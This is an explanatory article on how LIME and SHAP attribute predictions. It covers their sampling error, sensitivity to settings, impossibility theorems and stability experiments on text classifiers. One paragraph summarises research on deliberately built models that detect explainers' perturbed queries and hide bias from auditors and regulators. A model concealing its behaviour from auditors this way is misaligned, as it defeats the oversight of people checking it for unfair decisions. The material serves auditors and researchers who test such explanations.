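# How reliable are LIME and SHAP? Instability, deliberate manipulation and their use in audits

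## How LIME and SHAP explain a prediction by altering the input

LIME and SHAP explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model without examining the model's internal workings. They make many altered copies of the input, run the model on each and record how the output changes. From those changes they compute an attribution for each word or feature, which is a score for how much it contributed to the prediction. For a film review that a model has labelled negative, the result might be a short list of words with "dull" at the top. For a loan application, it might be a list of columns such as income, debt and age.

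Both methods give post-hoc explanations, which *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) defines as explanations of a model's predictions after its training. The alternative is a model simple enough to read directly, such as a short decision tree. Some post-hoc methods use gradients (how steeply the output changes with each part of the input), which usually require access to the model's workings to compute. LIME and the general version of SHAP need only black-box access (the ability to send inputs and see outputs). That is a large part of their appeal, and they have remained in use through several generations of models. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) lists them as common general techniques for large language models, and *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) still uses them as its examples of explanation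 by perturbation.

Many people have to judge a model without being able to inspect it. A bank may license its credit model from a supplier that keeps the details secret, and the bank's regulator is then even further removed from them. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of the firms using or planning to use AI said they only partly understood their AI, largely because other companies had built it. Among firms already using AI, 81% used some explanation method, and 64% used SHAP, one of the two most popular. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems in that year's survey and 53% of those that firms rated as high-materiality. Supervisors also worry that biases are more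 likely to go undetected when a model is too complex to explain, as Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) warn in *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper.

An example from the paper that introduced LIME shows what an explanation can do at its best. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, took a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It got 94% of held-out posts right. LIME then put much of the weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" turned up in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, so the classifier had picked up a quirk of the collection. The accuracy figure gave no hint of this. (Nobody had tried to hide the flaw, which makes this an easier case than some an auditor will meet.)

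### LIME for text, step by step

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Local" means that the explanation describes the model's behaviour only near one input. In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, Mardaoui and Garreau (2021) describe what the standard LIME software does.

To explain a prediction about a text with d distinct words, LIME first draws a number s from 1 to d, each equally likely. It then picks s of the distinct words at random and deletes them wherever they occur, so if "good" appears ten times and is picked, all ten are deleted. The result is a perturbed input, an altered copy used only to show how the model's output changes. LIME records which words remain as a row of ones and zeros. The model scores the copy, and LIME keeps the probability (say, 0.83 for "positive"), not just the label. By default, LIME repeats this process 5,000 times, a number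 known as the sampling budget.

The removal method is the rule for making a word count as absent. Deleting the word is one option. For models that depend on word order, the LIME documentation also describes a setting that treats each position separately and replaces the removed word with a meaningless filler string.

Copies close to the original count for more in what follows. The weight of a copy that has lost s of its d words is

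exp( −(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2v²) )

where 1 − √(1 − s/d) is the cosine distance between the copy's row of ones and zeros and the original's row of ones. The bandwidth v sets how fast the weight falls with distance, and its default is 0.25. (The software writes this as 25, because it multiplies distances by 100.) With a tenth of the words gone, the weight is about 0.98. With half gone it is still 0.50, and with nine tenths gone it drops to 0.02.

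LIME's explanations are therefore only loosely "local". Since s, the number of words removed, is equally likely to take any value, LIME removes slightly more than half of the words on average. In a long text, the copies that have lost more than half their words still carry a little under a fifth of the total weight. The explanation therefore depends partly on how the model scores fragments such as "film the of never", which no reviewer would write. These are called off-distribution inputs because they are unlike the inputs the model was trained on or receives in use.

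The weight also doesn't depend on which words were removed. A copy of "the film is not good" gets a weight of 0.91 whether it is missing "the" or "not", although removing "not" reverses the meaning.

LIME then fits a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the explained one. By default it is linear:

output ≈ β₀ + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + β_d z_d

Here z₁ is 1 if the first word is present and 0 if it is absent, and so on for the other words. The software chooses the coefficients that minimize the weighted sum of squared errors plus a penalty on large coefficients. Mardaoui and Garreau point out that the penalty hardly matters with 5,000 samples and a few dozen distinct words. Each coefficient β is the attribution of its word. A coefficient of −0.3 for "dull" means roughly that, across the weighted copies, the presence of "dull" lowers the positive score by 0.3. The user sees only the largest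 coefficients, ten by default, in order of absolute size.

Ribeiro and colleagues capped the number of words in an explanation because readers can't take in hundreds of weights. They also acknowledged that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input. The software returns R², which users can check to see how well the surrogate fits the model. But R² measures the fit on the perturbed copies, including damaged ones, so a good value doesn't guarantee a good fit on ordinary text.

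### Shapley values and the phrase "not good"

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, is based on a method from game theory for dividing a sum that several players earn together. Lloyd Shapley, who proposed the method in the early 1950s, imagined the players arriving one at a time and credited each with the change in the total on arrival. Because the credit depends on the order of arrival, he averaged it over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), treating features as the players and the model's output as the sum, as others had done before them.

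In symbols, with M features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i, and f(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The fraction with the factorials is the share of feature orderings in which the features in S, and no others, come before i.

Suppose a sentiment model gives a positive score of 0.5 to an empty text, 0.9 to "good", 0.4 to "not" and 0.1 to "not good". The two words can be added to the empty text in only two orders, with either "not" or "good" first.

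| Order of arrival | Credit to "not" | Credit to "good" |
|---|---|---|
| "not" first | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 |
| "good" first | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 | 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −0.45 | +0.05 |

The attributions are −0.45 for "not" and +0.05 for "good". They sum to −0.40, which is the prediction minus the score of the empty text (0.1 − 0.5). Shapley values always add up to the prediction minus the baseline, which is the output when no feature is present. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy.

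They also proved a uniqueness result that accounts for much of SHAP's reputation. Among all methods that explain a prediction as a sum of one score per feature, only Shapley values satisfy the adding-up rule and two further properties. The first is that a feature missing from the input gets a score of zero. The second, consistency, is that if a change to the model raises a feature's contribution or leaves it the same, whatever other features are present, the feature's attribution must not fall. However, the theorem takes the scores f(S) as given. A different removal method, such as masking instead of deletion, could change the scores of the partial texts and therefore the attributions, and the theorem would apply equally to the new attributions.

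Satisfying the adding-up rule is not evidence that the values divide the total correctly. The values for each single order in the table also sum to −0.40, as would −10 and +9.6.

Even a correct division of the score among the words loses information. Rebuilding the model's scores from the attributions gives "good" alone a score of 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, but the model gives it 0.9. For "not" alone, the rebuilt score is 0.05 and the real one is 0.4. The low score of "not good" comes from the two words together, which a list with one number per word cannot show. A reader who sees +0.05 next to "good" could easily conclude that the model barely responds to the word.

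### Kernel SHAP and background data

Ten features have 1,024 subsets and thirty have more than a billion, so exact calculation soon becomes hopeless for a model that one can only query. Kernel SHAP is the usual way round this. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's recipe (perturb, query, weight, fit a line) yields Shapley values if one drops the penalty and changes the weights. For a subset that keeps k of the M features, the weight must be

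(M − 1) / [ C(M, k) × k × (M − k) ]

where C(M, k) is the number of subsets of that size. At k = 0 and k = M the formula divides by zero and the weight becomes infinite. In practice this means that the fitted line has to pass exactly through the baseline and the prediction, and the adding-up rule follows from that.

In the two-word example, the regression line must start at 0.5 and the two attributions must sum to −0.4. The only data left to fit are the texts "not" and "good", which have equal weights. If the attribution of "not" is a, then "good" gets −0.4 − a. The squared errors are (a + 0.1)² and (a + 0.8)². Their sum is smallest halfway between −0.1 and −0.8, at a = −0.45, which is the Shapley value of "not" in the table.

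LIME gives a nearly empty text almost no weight, while Kernel SHAP gives it as much weight as a nearly complete one. With ten features, Kernel SHAP gives a subset that keeps one or nine of them a weight of 0.1, and a subset that keeps five about 0.0014. The reason, according to the documentation of Alibi, an open-source library of explanation methods, is that one learns most about a feature by removing it alone or by removing everything else. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a forerunner of the SHAP paper, compared the two weightings and found that they divide non-linear effects among the features quite differently. LIME and SHAP can therefore explain the same prediction differently even when both are calculated correctly.

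With more than a few features, Kernel SHAP runs the regression on a sample of subsets. By default, the SHAP software samples up to 2M + 2,048 subsets, where M is the number of features. That covers every subset for eleven features or fewer, but only 2,108 of about a billion for a review with thirty distinct words. Larger samples make the estimates less variable, and *FastSHAP* (2021), which proposes a faster method, notes that Kernel SHAP often needs many samples to be accurate. The regression forces the attributions to add up to the right total even when each one is well off, so a correct sum doesn't show that the sample was large enough.

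Although one can delete a word from a text, few models accept a loan application with no income on it. SHAP therefore simulates a missing feature using background data, a set of records that the user supplies. To treat income as absent, the software replaces the applicant's income with each income in those records in turn and averages the model's outputs. The baseline is the model's average output over the background data.

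Every attribution is thus a comparison with the background data. If a model gives an applicant a score of 0.3 and the background data are all past applicants, whose average score is 0.5, the attributions must sum to −0.2. If the background data are only the successful applicants, whose average is 0.8, the attributions must sum to −0.5. Both explanations can be right, even though the applicant and the model are the same. R Documentation's *kernelshap*, the manual page for another implementation, describes the values for up to eight features as exact with regard to the selected background data.

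On tabular data, this substitution also gives the model inputs unlike the real data, as LIME does with text. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values using an average that accounts for how features vary together in the data, but such averages are hard to compute, so Kernel SHAP commonly treats the features as independent. If it takes an age from another record but keeps the employment history, the model may have to score a nineteen-year-old with thirty years in the same job.

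### Chance, settings and deception

People call LIME and SHAP "unreliable" for at least three different reasons, and the remedy for one does little for the others.

The most obvious kind of error in a LIME explanation is random error. If a user explains the same review twice with different seeds (the seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices), LIME will delete different words, fit a slightly different line and perhaps report a different top ten. Ribeiro and colleagues called their method fairly robust to this sampling noise because it weights the samples by closeness, but the samples are still drawn at random. Drawing more samples can reduce the error, and Mardaoui and Garreau prove that LIME's coefficients settle around fixed values as the number of samples grows. Fixing the seed only makes LIME repeat the same output, with the same error, every time.

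Even with an unlimited budget and no random error, the attributions would still depend on the bandwidth, removal method and background data that the user chooses. Mardaoui and Garreau plotted LIME's coefficient for the word "came" in one text against the bandwidth v. The coefficient was negative near v = 0.1 and positive above 0.2, and they know of no principled way to choose v. The software version can also matter, because defaults change. According to the SHAP documentation, Kernel SHAP has selected the top ten features by default since version 0.47.0, whereas an earlier default used a different rule. These differences are not calculation errors, but an auditor who receives an attribution without its settings cannot know what comparison it makes, or whether someone tried several settings and kept the most flattering result.

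An explanation can also be wrong because someone wants it to be. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) considers a company that wants to use a biased model for decisions such as bail or credit and has to give customers and regulators black-box access. Because perturbed inputs look odd, the company can build a model that behaves one way on real cases and another way on anything that looks like an explainer's query. The paper's demonstrations use tables of personal and community data, while most of the evidence on instability in the following sections comes from text. Taking more samples does not by itself defend against such a model, since it only adds more queries of the kind the model detects. If an auditor gets the same innocent-looking list of features on every run, random error is probably small, but someone may still have built the model to produce that list.

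## What mathematical analysis shows about sampling error and settings

With enough samples, a LIME or SHAP explanation stops changing from one run to the next. Mathematical analysis can describe this stable explanation and bound the number of samples needed to reach it. The results apply to whole classes of models, not just those tested in experiments. However, they rest on assumptions, and many describe worst cases that may be far from typical.

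### What LIME settles on

For text, Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's coefficients concentrate around a fixed list of numbers, one for each distinct word. The list depends on the model, the text and the settings, but not on the seed. The reason is the law of large numbers. LIME computes its coefficients from averages over the perturbed copies, such as the average score of the copies that still contain "dull", and these averages settle down as the copies accumulate. (The proof leaves out the small penalty on large coefficients and the step that picks the top ten words.)

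In a long text with a wide bandwidth, where all copies count about equally, the limit has a simple form:

βⱼ ≈ 3 × (Aⱼ − Ā)

Aⱼ is the model's average score on the copies that still contain word j, and Ā is the average of Aⱼ over all the words. For example, if a model outputs 1 when "food" is present and 0 otherwise, copies with "food" average 1. Copies that contain some other given word average about 2/3, because a copy that still contains one word probably contains many. So "food" gets 3 × (1 − 2/3) = 1 and the other words get 0, as they should.

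Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas give sensible results for other simple models too. If the model outputs 1 only when two particular words are both present, each word gets a coefficient of about 0.5. With three required words, each gets about 0.3. For a linear model, the coefficients are roughly 1.36 times the words' true contributions, so their order is unchanged. Earlier work on tabular LIME proved that a column the model ignores gets a coefficient of exactly zero in the limit, but Mardaoui and Garreau could not prove the same for text. A small non-zero coefficient is therefore weak evidence that the model uses a word at all.

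Lopardo and colleagues extended the analysis to a small network with one layer of attention, the mechanism central to modern language models. LIME there replaces each removed word with an "unknown" token. A word's limit coefficient is then roughly proportional to the difference between its contribution and that of the token in the same position. If the two contributions are equal, the word gets a score near zero, even if it matters a good deal to the prediction.

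### A guarantee that asks for 10⁹⁵ samples

The theorem also comes with a sufficient sample size. For a model whose scores lie between 0 and 1, it is enough that

n ≥ 1.2 × 10¹⁰ × d⁹ × e^(10/v²) × log(8d/η) / ε²

where d is the number of distinct words, v the bandwidth, ε the error one will tolerate (over the whole list of coefficients) and η the chance of exceeding it. At the default v = 0.25, the exponential alone is e¹⁶⁰, or about 3 × 10⁶⁹. For a thirty-word text, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 6 × 10⁹⁵ samples. The software's default is 5,000.

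LIME may need far fewer than that. A text with thirty distinct words has only about a billion possible perturbed copies, and running the model once on each would be enough to calculate the limit exactly.

The number is so large because the proof repeatedly replaces quantities with their worst-case values and multiplies the results. At several points it gives every copy the weight of an empty text, about 0.0003 at the default bandwidth, although a copy with half its words left has a weight of 0.50. Mardaoui and Garreau themselves suspect that the power of d is too high. Their predictions were no less accurate for a text of 52 distinct words than for one of 29, and the coefficients clustered around the predicted values in repeated runs at the default budget.

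For a user with 5,000 samples, the theorem neither guarantees a small error nor gives reason to expect a large one. The ε² in the formula's denominator is more useful, because it means that making the error ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many samples.

### Why the sign of "came" depends on the bandwidth

In the text mentioned in the previous section, LIME's coefficient for "came" is negative near v = 0.1 and positive above 0.2. More samples would make the estimate at each value of v more precise, but the sign would still depend on v.

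The change in weights may explain how the sign can flip. Narrowing the bandwidth from 0.25 to 0.1 cuts the weight of a copy that has lost half its words from 0.50 to 0.014, while a copy that has lost a tenth of its words still has a weight of 0.88. The narrow bandwidth therefore measures the effect of "came" in nearly complete text, while the wide one also includes its effect in text with many words missing. A word can easily lower the score in nearly complete text and raise it when many other words are missing.

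Some explanations are less fragile. For a small decision tree, Mardaoui and Garreau compared bandwidths of 0.05 and 0.35 and found that the coefficients changed slightly but kept their order. A user who sees only one setting cannot tell whether an explanation is stable. Running LIME at several bandwidths is an easy check, and if a word's coefficient changes sign, that is a good reason not to rely on that word.

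### Explanations add up when models do

LIME's explanations are linear in the model. If a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its limit coefficients are the sums of theirs. This is because LIME chooses and weights the copies independently of the model, and the least-squares formula multiplies the model's scores by fixed numbers and adds them up. Shapley values are linear for the same reason, since each is a weighted sum of the scores f(S).

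Linearity lets us explain a complicated model piece by piece. Mardaoui and Garreau used a model that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". This model is the sum of two simple rules minus a third, which keeps a review containing all three words from being counted twice. The coefficients below are for a long text and a wide bandwidth.

| Rule | "food" | "about" | "everything" |
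|---|---|---|---|
| "food" is present | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "about" and "everything" are both present | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Minus: all three are present | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Whole model | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The exact Shapley values are close to these, at 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17. By the same logic, the explanation of a random forest is the average of the explanations of its trees. (Linearity also helps to predict how LIME will explain a model with a hidden biased part, which matters for the deceptive models discussed later.)

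### Random error in sampled Shapley values

The simplest way to estimate a word's Shapley value is to draw some orders of arrival at random and average the word's credit over them. The credit from a single random order equals the Shapley value on average, but varies around it with some standard deviation σ. The sum of n independent draws has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so the average has variance σ²/n and standard deviation σ/√n.

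Suppose two words have true attributions that differ by 0.02, and each draw has a standard deviation of 0.3. If the draws for the two words are independent, the difference estimated from n draws per word has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.3/√n.

| Draws per word | Standard deviation of the difference | Chance of ranking the words wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.042 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 7% |
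| 10,000 | 0.004 | about 1 in a million |

With 100 draws, the ranking is only modestly better than a coin toss. If the true difference were zero, more draws would not improve it beyond a coin toss. A list of thirty words is likely to contain several nearly tied pairs, so some reordering in the lower ranks is likely even when the top word is stable.

Kernel SHAP is harder to analyse because it uses the same random sample to estimate both how often features occur together and how the score varies with them. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, introduced a variant that calculates the co-occurrences exactly. They proved that it is unbiased and that its variance falls as 1/n, where n is the number of samples. For the original they could prove only that it converges to the right values, though in their experiments its variance also fell as 1/n and its bias was negligible. Despite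 these stronger guarantees, the variant needed far more samples than the original for the same accuracy, about thirty times as many on census data.

The 1/n rule lets users estimate the error during a run, attach confidence intervals and forecast how many more samples they need. Covert and Lee suggest stopping when the largest standard deviation is below, say, 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest attributions. If that gap is 0.6 and a single draw has a standard deviation of 0.3, the forecast is (0.3/0.006)² = 2,500 draws. This would put the two words above in the wrong order only about 1% of the time, but it wouldn't reliably separate words whose attributions differ by 0.002.

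Shapley estimates also have worst-case guarantees, and these require far fewer queries than the one for LIME. Li, Yu and Low (2026) show in *Adalina* that, for a close relative of Kernel SHAP, the sufficient number of queries grows only in proportion to the number of features. With thirty features, scores between 0 and 1, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, their formula gives about 300,000 queries. With 2,108 queries, Kernel SHAP's default for thirty features, it guarantees only an error below 1.2, which is no help when the scores run from 0 to 1. Here too the typical error may be much smaller, so an error estimate from the run itself is more useful than the bound.

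### Getting more out of each query

Covert and Lee also proposed paired sampling. Whenever the program draws a random subset of features, it also queries the subset made of all the other features. On four datasets, this cut the number of samples that Kernel SHAP needed by a factor of 2.5 to 14, about nine on average.

*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) offers an explanation of why pairing works. Any model's scores are the sum of an even part, which is the same for a subset and its complement, and an odd part, which has opposite signs for the two. The even part cancels out of every Shapley value, so it only adds noise to an estimate, and paired sampling removes it.

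The "not good" example from the previous section shows the effect. The odd part is half the difference between a text's score and its complement's. It is (0.5 − 0.1)/2 = +0.2 for the empty text, (0.9 − 0.4)/2 = +0.25 for "good", −0.2 for "not good" and −0.25 for "not". With the full scores, "good" got a credit of +0.4 when it was added first and −0.3 when it was added second. With the odd part alone, it gets +0.05 in both orders, which is the exact Shapley value. With more than two words, some scatter usually remains, but often much less than with the full scores.

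Pairing doesn't always reduce error, though. Covert and Lee proved that it does under a condition on the model, and Li and colleagues have since found exactly when it helps the unbiased estimators. It always helps them if the scores never change sign, as with probabilities. It can increase their error if a subset and its complement tend to have scores of opposite sign, which can happen if the model outputs log-odds. In the extreme case where one score is always the negative of the other, the second query is redundant and the mean squared error doubles for the same number of queries. For paired Kernel SHAP, *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that the errors follow a normal distribution in large samples, and reports very accurate estimates from a sample of 256 in one example.

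Newer estimators go further by using sampling only to correct an initial approximation. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, first fit an auxiliary model whose Shapley values can be calculated quickly and exactly. They then use random sampling to estimate only the difference between the original model and the auxiliary one. The better the auxiliary model fits, the less remains to be estimated. Across eight datasets, the error was up to 6.5 times lower than Kernel SHAP's and up to 11 times lower than the random-order method's.

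Li and colleagues' algorithm, Adalina, uses a simpler correction. It subtracts a running average of the model's scores, which provably lowers the error and needs little memory. In their tests, however, a form of unbiased Kernel SHAP could still do significantly better on Shapley values specifically. No single estimator is clearly best yet, so an auditor who reports SHAP values would do well to name the estimator as well as the budget.

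### Limits that no sampling budget removes

All these estimators converge on the same Shapley values, so any problem with using Shapley values for a task applies to all of them. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether attributions can be used for a common task, predicting how a model's output would change if a feature changed a little. A rejected applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help, and an auditor may want to know whether a feature affects the score at all.

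Their theorem covers attribution methods that obey the adding-up rule and have one further property: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature must get the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP satisfies both. The theorem then makes two assumptions:

- The feature takes continuous values, and the background data include some values outside the range of changes in question.
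- The set of models under consideration is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Under these assumptions, any attribution is compatible with any local behaviour. For example, if income is a model's only feature, SHAP's attribution to it is the applicant's score minus the average score over the background data. Suppose two models both give an applicant a score of 0.6, but around the applicant's income, the score rises with income in one model and falls in the other. Adjusting the scores each model gives to people with quite different incomes can make both averages 0.6. Income then gets an attribution of zero in both models, although the applicant's score depends on it in both.

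No rule for reading the attributions can therefore be reliable across all such models. If a rule has at least an 80% chance of correctly classifying any model whose score rises, then there is some model whose score falls that it will wrongly classify as rising at least 80% of the time. Someone who ignored the attribution and answered "rising" at random 80% of the time would do as well.

This is a worst-case result, but Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the methods do better on real models. They proved that the sign of the attribution differs from that of the local slope for between a quarter and a half of the curves in a family too simple to meet the theorem's conditions. They also trained small networks on five tabular and three image datasets and found that SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every test. A version of LIME that adds small random noise to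 the input did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

The theorem does not apply to LIME, whose coefficients need not add up to any particular total. It also does not directly cover text explanations, where a word can only be present or absent, but the same kind of mistake is possible there. In the "not good" example, "good" has a positive attribution of 0.05, yet deleting it raises the score from 0.1 to 0.4.

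Other impossibility results start from different assumptions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that giving each feature its own score can fail even for very simple functions if the features are correlated, and that scoring groups of features can avoid the problem. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) study models retrained with a different training seed. If two features carry much the same information, such as income and debt-to-income ratio, the retrained model may rely on either one. They proved that no ranking can then reflect each model faithfully, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order. More sampling does not help, because the models themselves differ, so an accurate ranking for this year's credit model may not hold for next year's.

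Despite these theorems, an auditor can test a specific question by querying the model directly. If the model is linear, attributions do recover its behaviour, and gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes. For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues propose changing the feature in question many times and recording the output. They prove that this works if there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change, because any real effect must then extend over a range of values wide enough for repeated queries to find. In their example, an auditor wants to know whether changing ten features by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 queries give a better than 90% chance of detecting such an effect, with no false alarms when the output does not respond at all. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features changed together, so the method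 suits narrow questions about a few features chosen in advance.

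## Experiments that repeat the same explanation

The most direct way to measure random error is to explain the same prediction many times and see what changes. The model, the input and the settings stay fixed, and only the seed differs between runs. (Explanations can also change when developers retrain the model, as *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) investigates with 200 retrained models, but that is a different question.)

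### A hundred runs on one input

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran LIME 100 times on each of several posts from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of about 20,000 messages from online discussion groups. One of their classifiers separated posts about electronics from posts about cryptography and got 92% of test posts right. LIME reported three words per run for this classifier, and for one post it picked "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" every time. On posts about Christianity and atheism, where LIME reported six words, the selection could change from run to run. The amount of variation therefore depends on the input as well as the method.

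The best-known early demonstration comes from Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) in *S-LIME*. They trained a random forest to tell malignant from benign breast tumours using 30 measurements, with about 95% accuracy. They then explained its prediction for one randomly chosen case 100 times, with 1,000 perturbed inputs per run and five features per explanation. Only three features appeared in every explanation, and the other two varied between runs.

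A hundred runs measure the variation for that case quite precisely, but one case can't show how common the problem is. The experiment also used only a fifth of LIME's default number of samples. Zhou and colleagues chose the five features with LASSO, a form of regression that drops weak features. LASSO tends to select some irrelevant features early, which adds to the instability.

### How the similarity measure affects the verdict

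Comparing hundreds of explanations requires a similarity score, and the choice of score can decide the verdict. Suppose two runs on the same film review produce these lists:

- Run 1: dull, slow, plot, acting, long
- Run 2: slow, dull, acting, plot, long

| Measure | Score (identical lists score 1) |
|---|---|
| Same top word | 0 |
| Share of top three in common | 0.67 |
| Share of top five in common | 1 |
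| Spearman's rank correlation | 0.80 |
| Share of words in the same position | 0.20 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.5 | 0.44 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.9 | 0.69 |

Spearman's correlation depends on how many places each word moves. Four words move one place each, so the correlation is 1 − 6 × 4 / (5 × 24) = 0.80.

Rank-biased overlap gives more weight to the top of the list. Imagine a reader who goes down both lists together and, after each place, continues with probability p. The score is the average share of words the two lists have in common at the point where the reader stops:

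RBO = (1 − p) × Σ p^(d−1) × (share of the top d words in common)

The sum runs over the depths d = 1, 2, 3, … For these lists the shares are 0, 1, 2/3, 1 and 1. The table divides each result by the score of two identical five-word lists, because that score would otherwise be below 1. With p = 0.5, half of the weight is on the top word, so swapping "dull" and "slow" lowers the score a lot. The same swap lowers it much less with p = 0.9.

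Real explanations produce equally wide ranges of scores. In *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) compared one pair of LIME explanations using nine measures and got values from 0.10 to 0.90. The pair came from slightly rewording the text, not from rerunning LIME on the same text. The lowest score came from a measure they call Kendall's tau, but their formula counts the words that changed position. The usual Kendall's tau counts the pairs of words that changed order and is much more lenient. For the two lists above, it gives 0.6 instead of 0.2.

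The right measure of stability depends on how people will use the explanation. Someone who reads only a short list of words needs the same words to appear each time. An auditor checking whether a protected attribute ranks among the top three features learns most from the share of runs in which it does.

### LIME on text at different budgets

Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, tested LIME on three kinds of text with three classifiers from the BERT family of modestly sized language models, which were standard at the time. They varied the number of samples per explanation from 1,000 to 7,000 and compared each explanation with one made at the default of 5,000.

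| Texts | Average length in tokens | Mean similarity | Lowest similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets (gender bias) | 11 | 82.0% | 75.5% |
| Descriptions of symptoms | 29 | 84.0% | 72.9% |
| Film reviews | 230 | 71.5% | 67.3% |

For film reviews, small changes in the number of samples still altered the explanations considerably when that number was below about 4,000. Burger and colleagues also point out that earlier work with only 500 samples exaggerated LIME's instability.

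These percentages reflect both the new random sample drawn for each explanation and the larger errors of explanations with smaller sample budgets. If the samples are independent, the variance of the difference between two estimates is proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the budgets. This sum is 0.0012 when comparing 1,000 samples with 5,000, and 0.0004 when comparing two runs of 5,000. The typical difference in the first comparison is therefore √3, or about 1.7, times what a user would see by rerunning LIME at its default of 5,000 samples.

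Another experiment in the same paper gives a cleaner figure, because it reran LIME on unchanged texts with a fixed number of samples for each dataset. On film reviews, with 4,500 samples, 82% to 83% of the top five words stayed in the top five, depending on the classifier. On the tweets, with 1,500 samples, 87% to 93% of the top two words stayed in the top two.

The percentages in the table may also not be comparable across kinds of text, because Burger and colleagues don't name the similarity measure behind them. If it was rank-biased overlap, which they use elsewhere in the paper, they may have set p to 0.32 for tweets, 0.49 for symptoms and 0.75 for film reviews. The top word would then carry 68% of the weight for a tweet but only 25% for a review.

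### SHAP on text, seed by seed

Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) provide better evidence on length in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*. They ran Kernel SHAP with five seeds on 500 texts from each of two collections, Yelp and MNLI, and compared every pair of runs. Yelp contains restaurant reviews, which a BERT model classified as positive or negative. MNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the model judged whether one follows from the other.

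| Sampling budget | Yelp: rank correlation | Yelp: top five shared | MNLI: rank correlation | MNLI: top five shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.06 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 1.1 | 0.24 | 1.8 |
| 2,000 | 0.37 | 2.5 | 0.52 | 3.2 |
| 8,000 | 0.63 | 3.7 | 0.76 | 4.1 |

According to Yang and colleagues, published work typically used 25, 200 or 2,000 samples per explanation. With 200 samples, two explanations of the same restaurant review shared about one of their top five tokens. With 2,000, they shared only half. Increasing the number of samples from 200 to 8,000 raised the computing time per review from 3.5 seconds to about two minutes.

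Here too, which method looks more stable depends on the measure. Yang and colleagues also tested the random-order method from the previous section, with 25 orders per text. On Yelp its rank correlation was 0.84, well above Kernel SHAP's 0.63 at 8,000 samples. But it shared only 3.4 of the top five tokens between runs, compared with 3.7 for Kernel SHAP. The average squared difference between attributions is even less informative, since it was close to zero for Kernel SHAP with 25 samples even though the rankings were almost unrelated.

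In both collections, agreement fell as texts got longer, and it had already fallen markedly at 20 tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest that single words and short phrases can have a large effect on the prediction, and that a sample of fixed size covers less of the possible combinations as the text grows.

Crowding is probably another reason. Eleven attributions spread evenly between 0 and 0.4 are 0.04 apart, while 101 are 0.004 apart. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so separating neighbours equally reliably in the longer list takes about a hundred times as many samples. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, tested this on artificial data with known importances. When they added features but kept the range at 0 to 0.4, a smaller part of the ranking stayed reliable.

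### Language models add a second source of chance

The classifiers in these tests always return the same score for the same text, but a language model that generates its answer by random sampling may not. Its explanation can therefore change even if the perturbed inputs are identical. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) prove in *llmSHAP* that Shapley values can then violate the adding-up rule.

In the "not good" example, the calculation uses the score of "good" twice, once to credit "good" and once to credit "not". Suppose the model returns 0.9 the first time and 0.7 the second. "Good" still gets +0.05, but "not" gets −0.35 instead of −0.45. The attributions then sum to −0.30, when they should sum to −0.40, the prediction minus the baseline.

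Naudot and colleagues store each answer and reuse it, which restores the adding-up rule. But the next run may store different answers. If it stores 0.7 for "good", the attributions become −0.05 for "good" and −0.35 for "not". They add up correctly, but the attribution for "good" has changed sign. Averaging several answers to each query reduces this kind of error but requires more queries.

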